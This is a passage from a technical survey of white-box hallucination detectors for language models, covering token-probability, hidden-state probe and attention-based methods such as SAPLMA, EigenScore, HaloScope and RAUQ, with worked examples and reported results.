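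HALT is a supervised detector that treats the top 20 logprobs at every position as a time series. Shapiro and colleagues trained a small neural network on logprobs obtained by running marked answers through Llama 3.1 8B. They scored it with F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 rose from 0.59 with one logprob per position to 0.64 with five and 0.67 with 20. Classifiers given only summary statistics of the same logprobs reached at most 0.43, so changes in the probabilities over an answer are also informative.

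### Confidence after an early error

Each token's probability is conditional on the text already written, so it measures how well the token fits that text, even if the text is wrong. Suppose the model extends its answer to "The capital of Australia is Sydney, so parliament meets in Sydney," and the first "Sydney" has a probability of 0.67, the second 0.98, and the ten other tokens 0.95 each.

The second statement is also false, and it depends entirely on the first. If the model would place parliament in Sydney only after naming Sydney as the capital, its probability of doing both was about 0.67 × 0.98, or 0.66. But a detector that scores the second "Sydney" by its token probability would use 0.98. Scoring the whole answer by perplexity does not solve the problem, because adding the second false statement lowers perplexity from 1.12 to 1.08.

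A better score for the second "Sydney" would include the uncertainty about the first. Token probabilities alone do not show which earlier tokens a later one depends on. Attention weights give some evidence of this, and Vazhentsev and colleagues use them to pass uncertainty from one token to the next.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that every method they tested became less accurate as they included later sentences of a biography. They suggest this happens because models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. Accuracy could also fall because models are confident in claims that build on their earlier errors, and the results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

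### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

Token probabilities become less trustworthy when developers turn a base model, which is trained to predict text, into an assistant. They do this through instruction tuning on example conversations, usually followed by training on human preferences or other rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models on multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answer options by the model's confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but widened the gap by 13.1 points, and the chat format widened it by another 2.7. With tuning and the chat format together, the gap grew from 6 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6 to 42 for Gemma 3 4B.

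Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training to predict text should remove calibration errors, while training on rewards has no equivalent correction. For example, a base model that gives 70% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time could reduce its training loss by lowering that confidence. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the version tuned only on example conversations were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed, so overconfidence from preference training affects text-only detectors too.

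*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) predicts that standard training will keep harming calibration until benchmarks measure it. A token-probability threshold chosen for one model may therefore fail on a later, tuned version of that model.

### What reasoning does to the probabilities

A model that reasons before answering may reach its conclusion long before it writes the final answer. The answer's tokens then only have to match the reasoning, so an error there can leave them with high probabilities. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured this on multiple-choice science questions:

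| Model | Reasoning first | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | no | 67% | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 88% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 91% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 98% | 0.77 |

Reasoning also cut the entropy over the answer options by 93% in the DeepSeek model and 72% in Llama. In one example, a model wrongly said that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer", both with and without reasoning. The detector gave the direct answer a high hallucination score but the reasoned one only an average score. Reasoning corrected many errors, and those that remained may have been harder to detect, which could explain some of the fall in AUROC.

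Agreement between samples can also make a model look less certain than its accuracy justifies. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

A detector can score the reasoning instead of the final answer. DeepConf averages a measure of token confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the score. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested it on 8,000 chains of reasoning from a small DeepSeek model. Its AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong chains for the same problem was 0.59 on competition maths and 0.63 on school maths, while preferring shorter chains gave 0.72 and 0.64. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's score was no better than chance. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer chain has more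 chances to reach a low average even if its reasoning is sound.

Length does not explain every result with token probabilities. On the answers that Shapiro and colleagues tested, length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. Mallappa also found that wrong chains had slightly more rapid fluctuations in confidence, which length did not explain, but the difference was too small to help choose between answers. Those tests covered only maths problems and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

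## Detectors that read hidden states

Many white-box detectors try to use the information that a model discards when it turns hidden states into token probabilities. They do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate from a hidden state how likely the answer is to be wrong. A probe needs very little computation and can run while the model writes, but it may work poorly on answers unlike its training examples.

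### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect answers marked right or wrong and run them through the model. They save the hidden state of one token at one layer, or the average over the answer's tokens, and fit a classifier to the saved vectors. The simplest classifier is logistic regression, or a linear probe:

p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose the hidden state for "Sydney" had only two entries, 1.5 and −0.5, and training had produced weights of 2 and 1 and b = −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe's estimate of the chance of an error would be 0.82. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the hidden state typically has 4,096 entries.

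Most probes read the hidden state of the answer's last token, because attention lets it draw on all the text before it. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that this hidden state detected errors better than an average over all tokens. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the two methods differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point.

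The best layer to read varies between models but is often near the middle. Early layers have combined little of the context, and the last layers mainly encode the next token. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the best. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of labeled examples.

### SAPLMA and the true-false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly by filling sentence patterns from tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by taking the number from another element's row. They then ran each statement through the language model and trained a small neural network to classify it as true or false from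 the last token's hidden state.

They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that this design was meant to make the classifier independent of specific topics. Azaria and Mitchell also had one of the two models, OPT 6.7B, write 245 statements of its own, which people then checked. About half of the statements in each test were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy:

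| Layer (of 32) | Llama 2 7B, new topic | OPT 6.7B, new topic | OPT 6.7B, its own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 56% |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 60% |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 64% |
| 32 | 71% | 64% | 62% |

The same classifier reached only 54% when it read vectors from BERT, a smaller and older language model. This suggests that the wording of the statements did not reveal whether they were true. SAPLMA also avoided some of the mistakes that come from using sequence probability to judge truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates", but SAPLMA gave the first statement a 0.03 chance of being true and the second a 0.62 chance.

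SAPLMA was less accurate on the model's own statements, which are closer to what a hallucination detector has to judge. It classified about 70% of them as true. Choosing a better threshold on some of the statements raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text, reached 84% on the full set when asked which statements were true.

### Measuring the spread of several hidden states

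EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE*, needs no training. Like semantic entropy, it measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, but it compares their hidden states instead of using an entailment model. It takes K answers, usually ten, and saves the last token's vector from the middle layer for each. After subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries, it computes the product of every pair of vectors. These products form a K × K matrix Σ, and the score is

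E = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI)

where I is the identity matrix and α is 0.001, which keeps the determinant above zero when answers are identical. A determinant is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, so the score is also their average logarithm:

E = (1/K) Σᵢ ln λᵢ

Take two answers whose vectors have length 1 after centring. If the product of the vectors is *s*, the eigenvalues are 1 + *s* + α and 1 − *s* + α:

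| Answers | s | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | 0.99 | 1.991 and 0.011 | −1.91 |
| Partly similar | 0.50 | 1.501 and 0.501 | −0.14 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

When the answers agree, all but one of the eigenvalues are close to zero, and their logarithms pull the score down.

With the original LLaMA 7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions about a passage in a conversation, compared with 0.75 for word overlap between samples and 0.64 for perplexity. On trivia questions with answers of one or two words, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.84 against 0.83). In *HaloScope*, Du, Xiao and Li (2024) later measured lower AUROCs for EigenScore with Llama 2 7B Chat, at 0.74 on trivia and only 0.52 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

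Like other methods that compare samples, EigenScore has difficulty detecting errors that the model repeats. Chen and colleagues clip the most extreme values in the second-to-last layer during generation, which should make the model less likely to repeat a confident mistake. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 0.01.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Semantic entropy needs about ten samples for every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead pay that cost only during training:

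1. The model answers each training question once with greedy decoding, and the researchers save a hidden state.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and they compute the semantic entropy by counting answers in each group.
3. They divide the questions into high and low entropy, at the threshold that makes the values within each group most alike.
4. A linear probe learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

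After training, the probe needs only one hidden state and no extra samples. Training doesn't require answers labeled right or wrong, because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, which measures the model's own inconsistency. The probe can read the hidden state at the end of the answer or at the last token of the question. Its predictions were only slightly worse from the question's last token, so a system could decline a question without first generating an answer.

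To check that the probe tracked the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to each trivia question. The passages raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had not been trained with such passages.

The probes detected errors less accurately than semantic entropy itself, and neither method is designed to catch errors that the model repeats in every sample.

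### Training without human labels

MIND, a detector by Su and colleagues, gets its training labels from Wikipedia. It cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the model continue the text. The continuation counts as correct if it starts with the entity from the article, and as a hallucination if the entity appears nowhere in its first sentence. A small neural network then learns to distinguish the two groups using the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

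This labelling takes little effort but is sometimes wrong. If an article says that someone was born in Leeds and the model writes "Yorkshire", MIND labels a true continuation as a hallucination. The probe is still useful. Su and colleagues compared detector scores with human judgements of sentences from six models, where a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. MIND's correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.52, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for SelfCheckGPT's entailment version. MIND took 0.05 seconds per response, compared with 15 seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

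HaloScope uses answers that the model has already given to users, without knowing which are wrong. It assumes that most are right and that the wrong ones lie further from the average hidden state in a few particular directions. The method subtracts the average from every vector and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions v₁ to v_k along which the vectors vary most. Each answer's score is

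ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (f·vⱼ)²

where f is the answer's centred vector and σⱼ measures how much the vectors vary along direction vⱼ. Squaring means that only the distance from the average counts, not which side the answer is on. HaloScope treats answers above a threshold as probable hallucinations and the rest as probably true, then trains a classifier on the two groups.

The formula does not refer to truth, so the main directions could reflect another difference, such as subject or length. In the experiments, however, they did carry information about errors. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B Chat, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for a classifier trained on labeled answers and 0.62 for semantic entropy. Du and colleagues still used labels for 100 validation questions to choose the layer, the threshold and the number of directions.

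An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Its AUROC in the same test was 0.61, or 0.68 when Du and colleagues trained it on the model's own answers. Kossen and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether such methods detect truth.

### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

The detectors above mostly give one score to a short answer or a sentence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as the model writes. The probes look for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies a definite group of tokens and a probe can flag it before the sentence ends.

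Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers to thousands of prompts about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

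Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on these labels. The linear probe reads each token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the earlier layers, so that training can also change the hidden states the probe reads. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. Training gradually shifts towards scoring entities this way, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

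These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

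The probes' lead over the other methods was largest on long answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy beat the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy roughly matched it on maths. Unlike the other methods, the probes had the advantage of learning from about 25,000 labelled answers. On LongFact, the same procedure labelled the training and test answers, so a probe could score higher by learning the procedure's mistakes.

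Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the best probes detected only about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. They estimate that reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way would also lose about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production use. It can also miss a false relationship between real entities, such as a real author credited with someone else's book.

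### Loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data

A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training set. If a model answers chemistry questions badly and geography questions well, a probe can score highly by recognising chemistry questions. Kossen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in one of their own tests. A set of biomedical questions included many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low semantic entropy because their answers can have few different meanings. A probe could probably score highly just by recognising the type of question, which may explain why even probes on very early layers did well.

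Accuracy often falls when the training and test data differ:

- **From written statements to a model's own sentences.** SAPLMA had almost no correlation with human judgements (−0.14 to 0.05) when Su and colleagues tested it on text that models had generated. They suspect that it had overfitted to its training statements, which did not come from the models being tested.
- **From short answers to long ones.** Obeso and colleagues' linear probes trained only on trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. More trivia examples did not close the gap. In the other direction, the loss was under 0.05.
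- **From one model's writing to another's.** MIND's correlation for Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.49 after training on that model's own text, and 0.24 after training on text that OPT had written.

SAPLMA's test on new topics did not reveal this problem, probably because most topics used similar sentence patterns. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changed the form of statements without retraining the probes. It concludes that the separation between true and false statements in the hidden states depends on the statements' superficial resemblance to the model's training data. If so, a better classifier would not fully solve the problem, because the hidden states would carry a weaker signal for unfamiliar wording.

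One remedy is to train the probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. The two kinds of probe scored within about 3 AUROC points of each other on questions like those in training, but the semantic entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 points higher on unfamiliar sets of questions, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to predict from its hidden states than its correctness, which depends on facts outside the model.

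PRISM, a method from 2024, places the answer in a prompt that asks whether it is true, and a probe then reads the hidden states for that prompt. Li and colleagues group it with detectors that use prompt-guided internal features. The prompt is meant to make the difference between true and false answers clearer and more consistent across subjects, so that a probe trained on one subject works on others.

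A probe can also read several layers at once. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) feed the last token's vectors from every layer into a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each layer. On tasks like those in the training data, with greedily decoded answers, this raised AUROC by only 0.1 to 2.5 points over a linear probe on the last layer. They report larger gains, including over semantic entropy probes, on subjects outside the training data.

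The best evidence for broader training data comes from Obeso and colleagues. They trained their main probes on long and short answers that five models wrote on many subjects. The probes did as well on medical answers, which were not in the training data, as on LongFact. The maths result is stronger evidence of transfer, because the solutions contained no entities to check and the errors were of a different kind. Training on text from other models also reduced performance less than it did for MIND. A Mistral probe trained on Llama's answers came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on Mistral's own answers. Probes also lost little accuracy when run on a model that had not written the answer.

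### What each detector has to read

The methods differ in how many hidden states they need and when they need them:

| Method | Layer | Vectors per answer | Earliest use | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | One, chosen by testing | One, at the last token | After each statement | Marked statements |
| EigenScore | Middle | Ten, one per sample | After all samples | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | One, middle to late | One | Before the answer | Semantic entropy from samples |
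| MIND | Last | One at a time | During the answer | Automatic, from Wikipedia |
| HaloScope | One, usually near the middle | One, at the last token | After the answer | Automatic; 100 questions for tuning |
| Entity probes | About 95% of the way through | One per token | During the answer | Web-search labels |
| Cross-layer probe | All | One per layer, at the last token | After the answer | Marked answers |

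PRISM needs an additional forward pass after the answer is complete, because the model has to read the answer inside the new prompt.

A linear probe leaves the model's output unchanged, and users can also apply it later to a saved transcript. Adapters change the model's weights and therefore its answers. Obeso and colleagues reduced this side effect by penalising differences from the original model's token probabilities during training. With a moderate penalty on Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities hardly changed and the AUROC on LongFact was still 0.89. EigenScore's clipping also alters the model's computation, so it requires permission to modify hidden states as well as read them.

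Storage is rarely a problem if the detector needs only one layer. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes, so one layer's vectors for a 1,000-token answer take about 8 megabytes. For a model with 32 layers, saving every layer's vectors would take about 260 megabytes. A probe that runs during generation can discard each vector right after scoring it.

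## Scoring uncertainty from attention maps without labelled data

Most detectors that read hidden states need training, because the entries of a hidden state have no fixed meaning. An attention weight is easier to use directly, because it always measures how strongly one token draws on another. Several detectors turn these weights into an uncertainty score with a formula instead of a probe. Most of the formulas also include token probabilities, so measuring how much the attention weights contribute takes some work.

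### Three earlier methods

Token probabilities do not show that a later mistake depends on an earlier one, as in the example where parliament meets in "Sydney". *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called Focus, which raises a token's uncertainty if the token attends strongly to earlier uncertain tokens. If the second "Sydney" attends strongly to the first, Focus adds some of the first one's uncertainty to the second, even though the second has a probability of 0.98.

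Focus also treats rare words and names specially, and it computes its scores with a proxy model. *HalluEntity* (2025), a benchmark for locating false entities in text, found that passing on uncertainty and filtering by entity type each improved Focus. But the uncertainty-based detectors it tested still flagged too much correct text.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, use attention to decide which words of an answer matter. After the model has answered, a further prompt asks it whether the answer is correct. The attention weights at that point show which answer tokens the model draws on for its verdict. Scaled to add up to one, they become the weights *w* in an average of logprobs:

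score = −Σ wₜ ln P(yₜ)

In the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney", "Sydney" might have a probability of 0.67 and the other five words 0.95 each. With equal weights, the score is 0.11. If "Sydney" has a weight of 0.6 and the other words 0.08 each, the score rises to 0.26, closer to the 0.40 for the one-word answer "Sydney". The method needs a validation set of about 1,000 samples from the same domain to select its attention heads, as Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*.

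LLM-Check, which Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024, includes a detector that uses attention alone. Its Attention Score comes from the determinant of the attention map. Because the map is triangular, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so for a text of N tokens

Attention Score = (1/N) ln det A = (1/N) Σ ln aᵢᵢ

A diagonal entry is the weight on the most recent token when the model chooses the next one. For the three-token map of "capital of Australia", the diagonal entries are 1.00, 0.27 and 0.09, and the score is −1.24. A higher score means more confidence. The method averages over all heads and includes the prompt tokens. It has not performed well in later comparisons.

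### A drop in attention at the wrong word

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, start from a pattern in a few attention heads. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. In layer 29, most heads gave little weight to the preceding token throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a high weight at nearly every word, but the weight dropped sharply at "falcon".

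They show similar drops where Llama gave Japan as the origin of fortune cookies and where Gemma 2 9B credited Mozart with the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The pattern also appears in summaries, including one where Llama gave a prison sentence as 10 months although the article did not mention its length.

These are hand-picked examples, so Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared average attention weights in right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The head with the highest average weight on the preceding token gave it clearly less weight in wrong answers. Averaging over all the heads in the layer hid most of the difference. The difference was also smaller for the second token back and almost zero for earlier tokens.

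### How RAUQ computes its score

Vazhentsev and colleagues built this pattern into a detector called RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification):

1. In each layer, select the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token across the answer.
2. Set the confidence of the first token, c₁, to its probability. For every later token, mix the token's probability Pᵢ with the confidence of the token before it, multiplied by the selected head's attention weight aᵢ:

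   cᵢ = αPᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

3. Compute the layer's uncertainty from the confidence of all N tokens:

   u = −(1/N) Σ ln cᵢ

4. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers in the middle third of the model.

The constant α balances the two parts. At α = 1, the attention weights have no effect and *u* is the logarithm of perplexity. At α = 0, *u* depends only on the first token's probability and the attention weights.

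Suppose α is 0.2 and an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. In one case the attention weights stay at 0.6, and in the other the weight drops to 0.1 at the second token:

| Token | Probability | Steady attention | Confidence | Drop in attention | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.90 | – | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
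| Uncertainty of the answer | | | 0.47 | | 0.93 |

The drop at the second token doubles the uncertainty and also lowers the confidence of the third token. Perplexity cannot distinguish the two cases because the probabilities are the same, which gives 1.16 in both.

This effect fades quickly. With an attention weight of 0.6, each step passes on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of any change in confidence. In the Australia example, the second "Sydney" comes six tokens after the first, so only about 1% of the change would reach it. Focus can use a direct attention link between the two words, so it suits errors that depend on a much earlier error.

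### Results on nine models

The main experiments cover four open-weight base models with 7 to 10 billion parameters and 12 sets of tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed PRR only up to the point where a user has discarded half of the answers, since discarding more is rarely practical. These are the averages over the four models, with equal weight for each kind of task in the last column:

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Translation | Mean |
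|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Simplified Focus | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Focus | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| SAR | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Attention Score | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The simplified version of Focus leaves out the proxy model and the special treatment of rare words and names. It did slightly better than the full method on average, though not on summaries.

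RAUQ has the highest mean, but its lead over perplexity is only 0.03. The lead is clearest on translation, where RAUQ beat perplexity with all four models, and there is no lead on summaries. RAUQ was also the best method on average in tests on five more models, which ranged from 360 million to 70 billion parameters and included two instruction-tuned ones. It added 0.3% to the time per answer in these experiments, while semantic entropy added 450%.

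Like other uncertainty scores, RAUQ misses confident errors. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked the 20 TruthfulQA answers from Llama with the highest uncertainty scores and the 20 with the lowest. They found that 19 of the highest-scoring answers were wrong, but so were 10 of the lowest-scoring ones, most of which repeated common misconceptions.

### The summaries in the 2025 version

An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, had more favourable results for RAUQ. Vazhentsev and colleagues reported a mean PRR of 0.414 for RAUQ and 0.307 for sequence probability, with the largest gains on summaries. The summarization results changed a great deal in the newer version. For the model Falcon 3 10B on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, RAUQ's PRR fell from 0.54 to 0.15 and perplexity's rose from −0.91 to 0.14. Falcon's scores on question answering and translation stayed the same. The negative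 PRRs for perplexity on summaries, mentioned in the section on token probabilities, come from the 2025 version and do not appear in the newer one.

The 2025 version set α to 0 for summaries and 0.2 for everything else. At α = 0, each token's confidence is the previous one multiplied by an attention weight, so confidence shrinks with every token. If the weights are all 0.6, the score is

u = −ln P₁ + 0.51 × (N − 1) / 2

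Excluding the first term, the score is 4.9 for a 20-token summary and 10.0 for a 40-token one, so it mostly measures length. The large gains may therefore have come from flagging long summaries, and they are weak evidence that attention can be used to detect errors.

The changing value of α also qualifies the claim that RAUQ needs no careful tuning. In the 2026 version, Vazhentsev and colleagues chose 0.2 using a small set of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from outside the test data, then kept it for every task and every base model. Most tasks did best with a value between 0.2 and 0.5, so the exact choice matters little there. Instruction-tuned models needed a different setting, with α = 0.9 and a confidence signal based on token entropy:

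sᵢ = ln V − Hᵢ

This replaces Pᵢ in the formula. V is the vocabulary size and Hᵢ is the entropy at that position, so this version needs probabilities for the full vocabulary.

When the token probabilities and attention weights are steady, the attention term makes up (1 − α) × a of each token's confidence, where a is the attention weight. With an attention weight of 0.6, that is 48% for a base model and 6% for an instruction-tuned one. Nearly all the models people talk to are instruction-tuned, so in practice RAUQ relies mainly on token probabilities.

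### How much the attention weights add

Vazhentsev and colleagues improved the Attention Score step by step on Llama 3.1 8B, which shows what attention can do without token probabilities:

| Detector | Mean PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.07 |
| Without the prompt's tokens | 0.10 |
| With RAUQ's selected heads as well | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 0.37 |
| RAUQ | 0.41 |

Together, excluding the prompt's tokens and selecting attention heads double the score, but attention alone still scores far below perplexity. Attention is useful as a supplement to token probabilities.

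Several variations of RAUQ made little difference. Choosing the best head in each layer with a small validation set gave about the same average PRR as the automatic choice. Scoring the drop itself, by comparing each attention weight with the average of the earlier ones, also gave about the same result, which is surprising because the drop was the reason for the method. RAUQ also uses only layers 10 to 22, while the pattern is clearest in layers 29 and 30 in the Llama examples.

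Removing the attention weights or the link to the previous token often made RAUQ much worse. However, the weights also make the score depend on answer length, so this result alone is not good evidence for the attention signal. Suppose that a model gives every token a probability of 1 and every attention weight is 0.6. With α = 0.2, the uncertainty rises with length, from 0 for a one-token answer to 0.34 for three tokens and 0.74 for ten. If the weights were 1, which is the same as leaving them out, the uncertainty would be 0 at any length.

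The question-answering results suggest that answer length matters. Almost all of RAUQ's lead over perplexity comes from one of the seven datasets, the science questions of SciQ, where RAUQ has an average PRR of 0.49 and perplexity 0.26. On the other six, RAUQ averages 0.375 and perplexity 0.374. Sequence probability, which also penalises longer answers but doesn't use attention, matches RAUQ's 0.49 on SciQ.

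The translation results are better evidence that the attention weights help. The effect of length levels off in longer texts. In the same example, the uncertainty rises only from 0.88 at 30 tokens to 0.92 at 60. RAUQ still beat both perplexity and sequence probability on translation with every model.

A simple control would be to replace every attention weight with a constant such as 0.6, which would keep the effect of length but remove the information about individual tokens. The closest experiment replaced the attention weights with Layer Integrated Gradients, a measure of how much each part of a layer contributed to the output. The mean PRR over seven sets of tasks fell only from 0.444 to 0.440. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that the method could work for models without standard attention. Another possible explanation is that the exact weights matter less than their general size.

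### Attention chains for reasoning answers

When a model reasons before it answers, the final answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Ideally, a detector would compute the probability of the answer over every line of reasoning that the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | reasoning, question) × P(reasoning | question)

The number of possible lines of reasoning is far too large for this. UQAC, the method of Li, Qiang and colleagues, uses attention to pick out the few tokens that matter most:

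1. Start from the tokens of the final answer and find up to three earlier tokens that they draw on most.
2. Repeat the search from those tokens until it reaches the question. The tokens found on the way form the attention chain.
3. Keep at most ten tokens of the chain, preferring those most similar to the answer.
4. Replace one of these tokens at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and add up the probability of the answer over all the versions.

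UQAC uses the 16 attention heads whose weights are most concentrated on a few tokens. It also corrects for the heavy weights that language models give to the most recent tokens and to the first token of the text, because these weights carry little information about meaning.

Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 10. The model writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26, and answers "26" with a probability of 0.99. The chain leads from "26" back to "36", which had a probability of only 0.80. If the alternative "38" had a probability of 0.15, and the model would then still answer "26" with a probability of 0.02, the confidence in "26" is

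0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.795

This is more realistic than 0.99. In the experiments, however, more realistic confidence did not mean better detection of errors. The table gives averages over nine models with up to 9 billion parameters. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

| Score | School maths: AUROC | Calibration gap | Competition maths: AUROC | Calibration gap |
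|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| UQAC | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

UQAC is better calibrated than either probability but has a lower AUROC than the probability of the whole response. Some of that probability's AUROC comes from response length, because wrong responses to maths problems tended to be longer. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks where lengths differed less, UQAC had a slightly higher AUROC than the whole-response probability (0.67 against 0.64).

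The improvement in calibration is also easy to overrate. Because the researchers balanced the test so that half of the answers were right, a detector that gave every answer 50% confidence would have a calibration gap of zero, even though its AUROC would be no better than guessing. Moving overconfident scores towards the middle narrows the gap even if the right answers lose as much confidence as the wrong ones.

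In a test of the attention chain, skipping the search and choosing tokens from the whole response by similarity alone lowered the average AUROC by one to two percentage points on three small models. The attention links therefore carry only a little information about which steps matter.

### Errors against a source and errors of fact

Attention might be more useful when the answer should come from a supplied document, because the attention map shows how much the model draws on that document. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested this by separating errors about what a source says ("intrinsic hallucinations") from errors of fact ("extrinsic hallucinations").

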